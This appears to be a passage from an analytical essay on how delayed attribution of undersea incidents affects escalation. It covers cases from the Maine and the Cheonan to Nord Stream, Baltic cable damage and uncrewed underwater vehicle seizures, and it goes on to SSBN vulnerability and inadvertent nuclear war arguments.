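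After that the government slowed down. President Lee Myung-bak's office warned against jumping to conclusions and at first would not blame North Korea. Salvage crews raised the stern on 15 April and the bow on 24 April. South Korean investigators worked with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The shape of the damage indicated an explosion in the water beneath the hull, which either a torpedo or a mine could have caused. On 15 May a fishing boat searching the site with a net brought up the propellers and motor of a torpedo, with a handwritten Korean marking inside. Five days later the investigators announced that a North Korean submarine had sunk the ship.

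The timing shows how much luck can matter. The American court of 1898 gave its verdict after 34 days. At the same point in their investigation, the South Koreans had both halves of the ship but had not yet found the torpedo. A government that had to decide then would have been choosing between theories without that evidence.

South Korea cut off most trade with the North on 24 May and closed its waters to North Korean ships, but did not attack. North Korea denied responsibility, Russian experts who reviewed the evidence reportedly doubted the conclusion, and some academics disputed the technical findings. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker.

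This looks like the restraint that premise 4 describes, but the 55 days may not explain it. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so Lee would have had reason to avoid a strike even if he had known the cause within an hour. Some public pressure was also against war. His party did badly in local elections on 2 June, after the opposition warned of war in its campaign.

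The restraint did not bring calm. In November North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people, and the South fired back within minutes. The North may have attacked because it had learned it could sink a ship without military punishment, but it had other motives too, including its long dispute over the sea border.

### Mines in the Red Sea, the Kursk and a collision between allies

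In the summer of 1984, explosions damaged nearly 20 merchant ships in the Gulf of Suez and the Red Sea. The first came on 9 July, but the pattern became clear only about three weeks and several explosions later. Suspicion fell on a Libyan cargo ship, the Ghat, whose voyage through the area in July had taken about twice as long as usual. By then the Ghat had gone home. Several navies searched for the mines, and British divers recovered a modern Soviet-made one, but it did not show who had laid it, and nobody retaliated.

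The loss of the Russian submarine Kursk on 12 August 2000 is closer to what a government might face after losing an uncrewed vehicle. Two explosions sank it during an exercise in the Barents Sea with 118 people aboard. Norwegian seismic stations recorded both, but the Russian fleet declared an emergency only about half a day later, after the submarine had failed to report. Senior Russian officers soon suggested that a foreign submarine had collided with it. The claim spared the navy some embarrassment, and many Russians found it credible because Western submarines had been watching the exercise. Salvage crews raised most of the wreck in 2001. In 2002 prosecutors concluded that leaking fuel had caused a torpedo to explode on board, though some retired Russian admirals still blame a collision.

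Moscow did not act on the collision theory. Relations with the West were fairly good in 2000, and Russia eventually accepted help from Norwegian divers. A similar loss during a crisis, with the same theory circulating for two years, might have had worse consequences.

The collision between the British submarine Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant in February 2009 took less than two weeks to explain. Both crews felt the impact, but the French navy first announced that its submarine had struck a submerged object, probably a shipping container. The two governments confirmed the collision on 16 February. As allies, they could compare the submarines' positions. Rivals would have had to reveal where their missile submarines had been, and each might have preferred to leave the mistaken explanation uncorrected.

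### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022 explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Within hours operators saw the pressure fall, and by the next day several governments spoke of sabotage. Many Western officials suspected Russia, while Russia accused the British navy. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in early 2024 without naming a culprit.

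German investigators traced the explosives to a chartered yacht and a group of Ukrainians. Euronews' *Man charged with sabotage of Nord Stream gas pipeline in German court* (2026) reported the charges against one of them on 1 July 2026, three years and nine months after the explosions. Serhiy Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian officer, went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October. He is accused of leading a team of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain, according to AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026).

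The indictment alleges that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the attack, according to German press reports cited in Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026). Kuznetsov's lawyers deny that he took part and say he was in Ukraine at the time. German prosecutors have issued seven arrest warrants. A second suspect is in custody in Croatia, after a Polish court refused, for lack of evidence, to extradite him. By early December the Hamburg court had held almost a third of its planned hearings. *Следствие подвели* (Boikov and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that the trial will run until June 2027 and that the court has set no date for a verdict.

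If the indictment is right, a reprisal against Russia in the autumn of 2022 would have punished the wrong state. That is a strong argument for waiting, although the affected governments had little reason to retaliate anyway. Nobody had died, neither pipeline was delivering gas, and NATO members were trying to stay out of the war in Ukraine.

Late attribution can also turn a possible quarrel with an adversary into one with a partner, as happened here over four years. By the time of the trial, Germany was Ukraine's biggest supporter. Clemens Fischer, an international lawyer quoted by Meduza, thinks a finding against the Ukrainian government would make it "very difficult" for Germany to keep up its unconditional support.

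### Anchors and cables in the Baltic

Since 2023 ships have repeatedly damaged Baltic cables by dragging their anchors. A dragged anchor also damaged Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, which failed on 8 October 2023. Finnish police took about two weeks to single out NewNew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong. The ship had lost an anchor, and investigators found a trail more than 50 miles (80 km) long across the seabed. The Maritime Executive's *China Drops Criminal Charges Against Captain in Baltic Anchor Dragging Case* (2026) reports that China did not cooperate with the Finns and later prosecuted the captain itself.

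Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the main charge on 18 November 2026 because they considered the evidence insufficient. They had been unable to bring key witnesses from mainland China, according to Demokraatti's *Kaasuputkikatkojaksi epäilty kapteeni vapautui syytteistä* (2026). The captain, who called the damage accidental, admitted two minor offences and was fined about $500. Mok (2026) estimates in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* that repairs cost €35–40 million. After more than three years, no court had decided whether the dragging was deliberate.

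Finland reacted much faster on 25 December 2024, when the tanker Eagle S damaged an electricity cable to Estonia. The authorities contacted the ship at 3.20 that afternoon, and the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secure. The tanker then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and severed four more cables before armed Finnish units landed on it by helicopter, meeting no resistance from the crew (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

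In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three officers, classing the damage as an "incident of navigation". *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute such an incident. An appeals court reversed the dismissal on 27 August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident, but ruled that the crew's conduct after the Finnish call was not accidental. The case went back to the lower court, but the three men had already left Finland.

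Finland seized the cargo ship Fitburg on 31 December 2025, the same day it damaged two telecommunications cables. The ship had dragged its anchor chain for about 130 km. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted the Russian captain and a crew member of aggravated sabotage, and sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the crew member to two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). The court found that they had acted intentionally. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain is appealing.

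The convictions do not establish that Russia ordered the damage. Martin reported in August that several European governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic incidents were accidents and not the Kremlin's work. The Fitburg verdict contradicts the accident explanation for one ship, but a crew can act deliberately without government orders.

Faster discovery helped Finland keep its response small, because catching the suspect ship while it was still nearby gave police and courts a way to respond. In 2023 the ship had left before police identified it. In 2024 and 2025 the authorities could stop the ship, question the crew and prevent further damage. These cases count against the view that delay is itself a safeguard.

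### Two readings of delay

The table measures each interval from the event itself.

| Event | Discovery of damage | Official attribution | Forceful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 1898 | At once | 34 days to a mine, with no culprit | War after 65 days |
| Red Sea mines, 1984 | First explosion at once, the pattern after about 3 weeks | Suspicion of Libya within weeks, never proved | None |
| Samuel B. Roberts, 1988 | At once | Within 4 days | Strikes after 4 days |
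| Kursk, 2000 | About half a day | Almost 2 years, to an accident | None |
| Vanguard and Le Triomphant, 2009 | At once, but not what each had hit | About 12 days | None |
| Cheonan, 2010 | At once | 55 days | None, but trade sanctions after 59 days |
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Within hours | Charges after 3 years 9 months, no verdict yet | None |
| Balticconnector, 2023 | Within hours | About 2 weeks to a ship, intent undecided | None |
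| Eagle S, 2024 | Same day | Ship the same day, intent undecided | Boarding within a day |
| Fitburg, 2025 | Same day | Ship the same day, intent after 10 months, under appeal | Seizure the same day |

Finding the cause took up most of the delay. Crews on ships and pressure gauges on pipelines reveal damage quickly, so premise 3 is weaker for ships and pipelines than for a lone submerged vehicle. The Kursk is the only vessel here whose owner took hours to realise something was wrong.

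To the sceptic, the delay gave leaders time to investigate and let tempers cool. Early explanations were often wrong. The French navy suspected a container, Russian officers suspected a foreign submarine, and a South Korean crew fired at what turned out to be birds. Governments that waited could replace these guesses with evidence such as wreckage, serial numbers or a ship's track. Most of the incidents also ended without a military attack.

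Critics can answer that the delay let suspicion harden before the facts were known. Newspapers had five weeks to prepare Americans to blame Spain for sinking the Maine. The court then gave them the finding they needed, that a mine had destroyed the ship, though it did not say who was responsible. Russian officers publicly blamed a collision for the loss of the Kursk before anyone had examined the wreck. Once officials have named a culprit, a later correction embarrasses them, so they may use an inquiry to look for evidence that supports their claim.

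Both things can happen within one incident, so the length of the delay probably matters less than what people can do with it, particularly whether they can obtain physical evidence. The Maine inquiry had only naval officers, who had reason to blame a mine rather than a failure aboard one of their own ships. The Cheonan inquiry in 2010 had foreign experts and better science, and its investigators raised the wreck before reaching their conclusions.

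### How much the cases can settle

If the Baltic incidents count as one case, two of the eight cases (25 per cent) led to a military attack. Even if these were a random sample of similar incidents, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3 to 65 per cent, so delay could be very safe or very dangerous.

Famous cases of unexplained damage to ships make attacks look like a more common result than they are, because historians are more likely to remember incidents that led to wars. Suppose 100 ships suffer unexplained damage and 5 of the incidents lead to an attack. All 5 become famous, but only 10 of the other 95 do. Attacks then follow 5 of the 15 famous incidents, or one in three, when the true rate is one in twenty. Secrecy has a similar effect on undersea incidents, because two navies that settle a collision privately may leave no public record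 of it.

A government's willingness to fight may also affect how long its inquiry takes, since it can prolong the inquiry to avoid a fight or hurry it if it wants one. In that case, South Korea's 55 days would be a result of its restraint, not the cause. Testing this would require comparing governments that had similar motives but learned the truth at different speeds, and these cases differ in almost every other way. The United States was far stronger than Spain or Iran, whereas South Korea faced a nuclear-armed neighbour.

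Evidence from within each case is somewhat better. The Maine shows that pressure for war can rise while people wait, and that a formal inquiry can add to it. The Cheonan shows that decisive evidence can turn up after seven weeks. We can't tell from either case how often this happens, but it is wrong to claim that delay always calms a crisis or always inflames it.

### What deniability does to the attacker

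A slow investigation affects whether a state attacks, as well as how the victim responds. Suppose a state would gain 10 units of value from an attack but lose 50 if others blamed and punished it. The attack is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. Anything that makes attribution harder lowers that chance and makes the attack more tempting. Delay can also shrink the penalty, because a government may be less willing to punish an attack after three years and two elections have passed.

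An uncrewed vehicle can make an attack harder to trace because it has no captain to arrest and no crew who might talk, and its owner can claim that it malfunctioned or belonged to someone else. Finland could convict two men over the Fitburg because it had caught them. But a vehicle can still leave wreckage as evidence, as the torpedo that sank the Cheonan did, and several identical mines can reveal which navy owns them.

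Quickly blaming a distrusted state on weak evidence can weaken deterrence as well as punish the innocent. Anchors and fishing gear often break cables, so such a state may be blamed for damage it did not cause. In the example, an attacker facing a 60 per cent chance of punishment would lose an average of 30, which is enough to deter it. If the state also faces a 45 per cent chance of punishment when it does nothing, attacking raises its expected loss by only 7.5, less than the 10 it would gain.

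Deniability has some calming effects too. A victim that does not want a war can accept a doubtful denial and hold back without looking weak, which is harder after an open attack. An anonymous attack is also a poor way to force concessions, because the victim doesn't know whose demands to meet. It is more useful for destroying something, such as a cable or sensor network, whose loss helps the attacker even if no one knows who did it.

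The attacker may still misjudge how much proof the victim will require. Iran denied responsibility for mines in the Gulf, and the evidence against it was never conclusive in court, but the United States decided within four days that the evidence was good enough.

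## Incidents with uncrewed vehicles so far

No two armed uncrewed submarines are known to have fought. The public record up to December 2026 consists of a few seizures, a series of vehicles that fishermen pulled from the water, and an attack on a submarine in port. None of these incidents started a wider fight. The slow pace of events under water could be the reason, but governments may also be unwilling to fight over a machine.

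### The glider that China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship Bowditch was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles (93 km) north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy salvage ship that had been following the Bowditch lowered a boat, whose crew took one of the gliders from the water within about 500 metres of the American ship. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for the glider back. The Chinese ship's crew acknowledged the call and left with it.

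The Pentagon announced the seizure on 16 December and demanded the glider's return. The next day both governments said that China would give it back, and on 20 December a Chinese vessel handed it to an American destroyer near where it had been seized. The glider cost about $150,000 and measured things like salinity and temperature. Donald Trump, then president-elect, condemned the theft on Twitter and later suggested that China should keep it.

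According to CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, China called the uncrewed vehicle it had taken a "hazard to navigation", while the United States claimed it was a "sovereign immune vessel", which no other state may seize.

The glider was an undersea vehicle, but its owner watched the seizure and knew at once who was responsible. Negotiation took up the five days, so the case is weak evidence about what governments do when news arrives late.

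Iran did something similar on the surface in 2022. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guards ship took an American sailing drone in tow in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after a US Navy patrol ship and a helicopter had arrived. Days later, an Iranian warship in the Red Sea picked up two more and kept them overnight while two American destroyers waited nearby. Iran also said the drones were a danger to shipping. The warships that gathered around the drones had hundreds of people aboard.

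### Vehicles that fishermen found

Philippine fishermen found five underwater vehicles between July 2022 and December 2024. They told the police, who told the navy, according to GMA News' *Navy*. The navy's spokesman, Rear Admiral Roy Vincent Trinidad, said such vehicles are hard to detect until they surface.

Investigators took three of the five drones apart. Fishermen had found these three in July 2022, August 2024 and October 2024, according to the Philippine broadcaster Bombo Radyo. On 15 April 2025, six months after the last find and 33 months after the first, Trinidad put the likelihood that China had deployed them at 55 to 80 per cent. He based the estimate on the components inside, according to Inquirer's *Tests show underwater drones found in PH likely from China*. Even after examining the drones, the navy was only about as sure that China had deployed them as the officer in the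 earlier example was, after two sonar alerts, that anything was there at all.

A vehicle's components are better evidence of who built it than of who launched it, since a Chinese company can sell a glider to anyone. Communications equipment is stronger evidence of who operated it. One vehicle contained a China Telecom SIM card, according to PTV News' *Drones found in PH waters 2022-2024 possibly from China* (2025), and the military said at least one had sent a signal to China (ABS-CBN's *Captured underwater drone sent messages to China* (2025)). The vehicles had been collecting data on water depth and how sound travels, which would help a submarine hide or help a navy find one.

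Philippine officials disagreed about how strong the evidence was. The Independent quotes Jonathan Malaya, spokesman for the government's task force on the disputed waters, calling it conclusive. A foreign government trying to predict Manila's response could have prepared for either a firm accusation or a hedged one.

Indonesian fishermen have made similar finds since 2019. Wong's *Underwater gliders found in Indonesian Waters* lists vehicles recovered in the Riau Islands in March 2019, near the Masalembu Islands in January 2020 and off Selayar Island that December. Analysts thought the Selayar vehicle was Chinese, but the head of the navy said it had no markings to show where it came from.

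On 6 April 2026 a fisherman found a 3.7-metre object near the Lombok Strait, one of the main routes between the Indian and Pacific oceans. The Star's *Indonesia probes torpedo-like object found in its waters* (2026) reports that he told the authorities immediately. Police found no explosives or radioactive material, and the lettering suggested that it was a Chinese device for measuring currents (Xavier, *"Torpedo-like" object of suspected Chinese origin found in Indonesian waters*). The object also carried the logo of a Chinese state shipbuilder. Nearly two weeks later it was still uncertain whether any state was responsible for it and which way it had been travelling (Liliansa, 2026, *Indonesia Discovered a Subsea Spy Drone. Is it Legally a Ship?*).

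These finds fit premise 3 well. The coastal states learned of the vehicles by luck, in some cases perhaps months after the vehicles had entered their waters, and then spent weeks or years trying to identify them. Both governments opened inquiries and neither used force. But fishermen mostly find vehicles that have broken down, drifted or surfaced, and nobody knows how many others passed through unnoticed.

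### Iran's capture of an American vehicle in September 2026

On 6 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked an American uncrewed submarine as it tried to enter the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later they said they had captured one at dawn, and published pictures of a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle made by Anduril. They did not link the two events.

Iran says it captured the drone in a "complex intelligence-led" operation, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) said that an older drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying, and that it carried no classified sonar or radar. If it was drifting at half a knot, it would have covered 12 nautical miles in a day, enough to take it from one country's waters into another's.

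Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, confirmed the capture on 9 September. He said the vehicle had operated in the region for months and was designed for places where capture was "an expected possibility" (Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). Analysts expected Iran to take the hardware apart (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*).

The United States does not appear to have retaliated for the capture, but it had been at war with Iran since February. *US Responds To Iran's Claim Of Seizing Underwater Drone* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that the United States destroyed five Iranian tankers around the same time. A $2.5 million vehicle was a minor loss by comparison. The "malfunction" may also have given American officials a reason not to respond, since they could describe the loss as a breakdown followed by salvage, and Iran could still celebrate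 a victory.

### The attack at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced it had hit a Russian submarine in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk with a Sub Sea Baby underwater drone. The target was a Kilo-class diesel-electric submarine, which can launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. The SBU published video of an explosion beside the quay and said the submarine was out of action. Russia's Black Sea Fleet said the same day that the attack had failed and had harmed no vessels or sailors. Satellite pictures showed damage to the quay but did not make clear how badly the explosion had damaged the submarine.

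None of the expected delays occurred. The moored submarine was easy to find, and the explosion in the harbour had many witnesses. The attacker wanted publicity, as in the sinking of the Iranian frigate Dena, and claimed responsibility within hours. Only the extent of the damage remained in dispute.

It is hard to say whether the attack escalated the war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting at full scale for almost four years, and Russian strikes on Ukrainian ports continued as before. A state at peace would probably have reacted very differently to finding one of its submarines damaged at its moorings.

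### Whether an empty vehicle calms a crisis

The best evidence that states respond less forcefully to the loss of an uncrewed vehicle than a crewed one comes from aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone near the Syrian border. Russia denied losing one and did not visibly respond. The following month Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombarding Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacking a Turkish supply convoy, sending warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposing sanctions on Turkey.

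*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) opens with this comparison. It is imperfect because the jet was worth more and was the second Russian aircraft lost in six weeks, and because Moscow could plausibly deny that the drone was its own. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran experiments in which participants chose a response to an opponent shooting down an aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that the aircraft was a drone for some participants and crewed for others. A second set of scenarios tested how people would respond to a foreign aircraft intruding into their own airspace.

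Lin-Greenberg surveyed members of the public and military personnel. Military participants also played the scenarios as wargames, in which teams had to agree on what to do. Lin-Greenberg recruited participants at two US Air Force colleges, Harvard's Kennedy School and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and supplemented the experiments with case studies of American reconnaissance flights in the Cold War and Israeli drone operations. The results strongly supported the theory that drones make states more willing to start military operations, but that losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a crewed aircraft.

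The two effects pull in opposite directions. The expected number of escalations a year is the number of missions, times the chance of losing the vehicle on each, times the chance that a loss leads to escalation. With invented figures:

| | Missions a year | Chance of loss | Chance a loss escalates | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10 | 1% | 50% | One in 20 years |
| Uncrewed, used cautiously | 20 | 1% | 10% | One in 50 years |
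| Uncrewed, used boldly | 40 | 3% | 10% | One in about 8 years |

In this example, the loss of an uncrewed vehicle is one-fifth as likely to escalate as the loss of a crewed one, but that advantage disappears if a navy runs four times as many missions and takes three times the risk on each.

Panter expects this kind of boldness and compares it to moral hazard, the economists' term for insured people taking more risks. A navy that thinks an empty vessel is harmless may send it closer to a rival's coast or defences, and the rival may conclude that the navy is preparing for an attack. There is some evidence that navies will take such risks. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, stresses that the Dive-LD's design allows it to be used in contested waters, and Luckey has said much the same. In July 2026 a private Californian company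 said one of its sea drones had come close enough to film a Chinese warship in the Philippines' economic zone (The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters*, 2026). The claim that rivals will mistake such visits for preparations to attack remains a prediction.

The Forge uses three aerial incidents to argue that moral hazard already causes escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. Iranian commanders said they had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. Trump ordered air strikes, then called them off shortly before they were due, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. Trump said killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The lack of a crew may have encouraged Iran to shoot, but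 it also helped stop the American air strikes.

In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and bombed the base that launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded with a wider attack on Syrian air defences and Iranian positions. The Forge traces the escalation to the drone, but the larger round of strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet, as Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict. In the third incident, in 2023, a Russian fighter damaged an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and the Reaper crashed. The United States did not retaliate with force.

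### Why the sea may be different

The participants in Lin-Greenberg's scenarios knew what had happened to the aircraft and who had done it, but the owner of an underwater vehicle that stops communicating may know neither. If officials fear that the loss is the first of several, it could alarm them more than if a single drone were shot down in plain view.

Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones restrain escalation by collecting information, which lets leaders choose smaller and better-aimed responses. This works for an aircraft that sends back live video, but it will work much less well for a vehicle that reports every twelve hours, because its information may be out of date by the time it arrives.

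Panter gives another reason not to apply lessons from aircraft to ships and submarines: navies have used too few uncrewed vessels, for too short a time, to provide much evidence. He does say that putting sensors and weapons on separate vessels could help a rival tell a scout from an attacker, though often not under water.

CNA's study of maritime systems expected between 2017 and 2025 concluded that uncrewed systems can make deliberate escalation more likely by giving leaders new options that put none of their own people in danger. They can make inadvertent escalation more likely because states have not settled what they may do to each other's vehicles, and accidental escalation more likely because machines malfunction or stray. They can also widen the gap between what a government wants and what its forces do, for example when a distant operator is unfamiliar with local orders.

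The last two conclusions each include reasons to expect more escalation and reasons to expect less. People may be careless about the consequences of using or attacking a machine, but they may also be more patient when defending one, since they can accept the risk of letting the other side shoot first. A victim may feel less pressure to retaliate when nobody has died, unless the technology is valuable enough to rescue or destroy. The Forge lists CNA among those who think these systems are escalatory, which is only partly right. CNA shows convincingly that they could make escalation more or less likely, but offers no way to tell which effect is stronger.

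### What an empty ship means, politically and legally

Navies send ships to contested waters partly to show that they are willing to defend a claim. A warship with 300 sailors aboard does this well because its government could hardly ignore an attack on it. Richard Dunley, a naval historian, argues that such missions need people aboard and that rivals may doubt the commitment behind an uncrewed vessel. In *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?* (2024), he adds that operators and adversaries are still working out what status uncrewed vessels have.

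Treating uncrewed vehicles as expendable complicates the argument that they reduce tension. If a government cares little about losing a vehicle, sending one shows little resolve, and a rival has less reason to leave it alone. A government that then wants its vehicles taken seriously may have to respond forcefully to the next seizure, even though it had called them expendable.

The legal status of uncrewed vehicles is unsettled. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025), a study for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that experts are moving towards the view that a vehicle can be a ship without a crew. It is more doubtful that such a vehicle can be a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Some lawyers think remote supervision would meet this requirement. Other vehicles may count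 only as devices, sensors or weapons.

Whether an underwater vehicle counts as a ship affects what a coastal state may do. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. An underwater vehicle must surface to use this right, and its passage is not innocent if it is gathering information against the coastal state. A vehicle that is not a ship probably has no such right, though it may still be immune from seizure if it is government property. The Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights* concludes that Indonesia could confiscate the Lombok object if it was not a ship, but that doing so would put Indonesia at odds with major powers that treat such vehicles as ships.

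Two governments could therefore each believe they were acting lawfully while one seized the other's vehicle, which is how inadvertent escalation begins. Baker expects rivals to tolerate most surveillance by uncrewed vehicles and to react most strongly to physical attacks, but she worries that minor incidents could accumulate until one triggers escalation. She acknowledges that legal gaps do not directly create a risk of escalation.

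The legal confusion may even have helped resolve the 2016 incident. China called the glider an unidentified object that its sailors had examined for safety, which let it return the glider without admitting to a seizure. A clear rule might have made the seizure less likely but also made it harder for China to back down.

### Separating the missing crew from the slow pace

The sceptical argument is about the pace of events, but the restraint in these cases may be explained by the absence of casualties instead. Sorting some of the incidents by pace and by casualties helps a little in distinguishing the two explanations.

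| | Known at once | Late or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **People aboard** | Russian jet, 2015: strikes and sanctions | Cheonan, 2010: trade sanctions, no strike |
| **Nobody aboard** | Russian drone, 2015: no visible response. Glider, 2016: protest and return. Global Hawk, 2019: strike cancelled, cyberattack | Philippine and Indonesian finds: inquiries |

The incidents in the left-hand column all became known quickly, so pace cannot explain why Russia reacted so differently to losing a jet and losing a drone, which supports Lin-Greenberg's view. South Korea had strong reasons for restraint whatever the pace, so the upper row is weaker evidence for the sceptic than it seems.

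The fishermen's finds are the only entry that is both slow and uncrewed, and they provide almost no evidence about whether delay prevents escalation. China would hardly have gone to war over a lost survey glider even if it had learned of the loss within a second. A better test would be the unexplained loss of an armed vehicle worth tens of millions of dollars during a crisis between states that were not already fighting, but no such case is publicly known.

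A state that loses an uncrewed vehicle has no deaths to avenge, which makes restraint easier. This does not apply when an uncrewed submarine sinks a frigate, because the attack may kill more than a hundred people.

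## Missile submarines and pressure that builds over days

Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles. A state relies on them for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If an SSBN sinks, the state loses the crew and part of that capability, and may not know for days whether an enemy was responsible. The pressure to use nuclear weapons could then grow even if every step took days and people made every decision, which is the most serious form of the case against premise 4.

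### Posen's argument

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. He worried about fighting between NATO and Soviet navies off northern Norway. The Soviet Northern Fleet kept many of its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) in the same waters as its attack submarines, which NATO would have to fight to protect its Atlantic shipping. Posen developed the argument in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992).

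1. A conventional war begins, and one side hunts the other's attack submarines.
2. The hunters enter waters where SSBNs patrol. They cannot reliably tell the two types apart, so they threaten or sink some SSBNs too.
3. The owner learns that SSBNs are missing, but not whether the enemy sank them by mistake or has set out to destroy its nuclear forces.
4. The owner expects to lose more, and feels pressed to use its nuclear weapons while it still has them.

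This can happen even when equipment works properly and everyone follows orders. Posen thought that armed forces prefer to attack, that an enemy can easily mistake defensive measures for offensive ones, and that leaders know little about a war while fighting it.

Step 4 is the least convincing if it means launching everything. A government that fired its missiles to avoid losing them would start the nuclear war the missiles were supposed to prevent. It would usually have an alternative, since a single surviving SSBN can carry dozens of warheads. But leaders could do many things short of that, such as sending every available submarine to sea, moving land-based missiles out of their bases, letting commanders fire without further orders, or using one nuclear weapon against the ships hunting their submarines. The first three might look to the other side like preparations for a nuclear strike.

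The pressure to fire early was greater when missiles had shorter ranges. Moltz (2012) notes in *Submarine and Autonomous Vessel Proliferation* that America's first Polaris missiles had a range of only 1,200 miles (1,900 km), so the submarines had to patrol close to their targets and to enemy defences. In the 1970s both superpowers acquired missiles with a range of nearly 5,000 miles. Soviet submarines could then strike the United States from protected waters near home, called bastions.

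### Ball on the Pacific

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, examined similar dangers in *Nuclear War at Sea* and returned to them in *Provocative Plans* (1991), a study of American plans for the Pacific. Under these plans, American attack submarines would leave Hawaii and San Diego for Soviet waters during a crisis, preferably 10 to 30 days before any fighting. Ball objected that Soviet leaders would probably not have decided by then whether to fight, and that the submarines' departure could influence their decision.

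An American admiral said in 1977 that all submarines were "fair game" in a conventional war, and in 1985 the navy secretary said the navy would attack Soviet SSBNs "in the first five minutes of the war". Ball concluded that Soviet leaders might have to choose early in a conventional war between launching their submarines' missiles and losing them. The American government would have had trouble reassuring those leaders, because its attack submarines might contact headquarters only once every 12 hours.

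An arms control agreement that cut the Soviet Pacific force to about seven SSBNs would have made those submarines more vulnerable. Ball also estimated that one would normally be at sea, with one or two more on alert at the pier. Another one or two could sail within 48 to 72 hours, leaving three or four in harbour as easy targets. The seven would carry 12 to 14 per cent of Soviet strategic nuclear forces, and the United States had about 30 attack submarines to use against them.

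Part of Ball's argument is now out of date. Attack submarines on both sides carried nuclear torpedoes or rockets, and Ball feared that a trapped captain might use them. A few months after the study appeared, the United States announced that it would withdraw such weapons from its ships and attack submarines.

Defenders of the American plans thought that threatening SSBNs would tie down Soviet attack submarines as guards and press Moscow to end the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1986). Dismukes (1987) reports in *Strategic ASW And The Conventional Defense Of Europe* that navy leaders considered the nuclear risk small because events on land would dominate any Soviet decision to fire.

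American officials also often said that the Soviet Union expected attacks on its SSBNs. If it did, sinking one would have been less of a shock and less likely to look like a new kind of war. But Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985*, suggests that American statements may have encouraged that expectation. And a navy that threatens an enemy's nuclear forces to make it surrender can hardly count on that enemy not feeling threatened. The two sides never fought, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have reacted.

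### Talmadge on China

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Talmadge (2017) applied Posen's reasoning to a war between the United States and China. Talmadge argued that such a war would put real pressure on China's nuclear forces and that wartime fear would make the threat look worse. Chinese leaders could then reasonably suspect that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. Limited nuclear use might seem their "least-bad response".

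Submarine warfare is the first example in *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, a shorter version of the argument that Majalla reprinted. If China used its attack submarines to blockade Taiwan, the US Navy would hunt them. Some might be escorting SSBNs, and an American crew might fire without knowing which type it had found. Sinking only attack submarines would still remove the SSBNs' protection. Both types also depend on the same transmitters ashore. Destroying those to hamper the attack submarines would also cut Beijing off from its SSBNs, possibly before the Americans had sunk any of them.

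Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of this "somewhere between nil and zero" in a reply republished by Arcanum. He disputed the assumption that the United States would begin with a full-scale assault on military targets in mainland China and on Chinese submarines, and expected a more limited maritime campaign. His objection to Talmadge's wider scenario is fair, but the US Navy would still hunt submarines in a maritime campaign.

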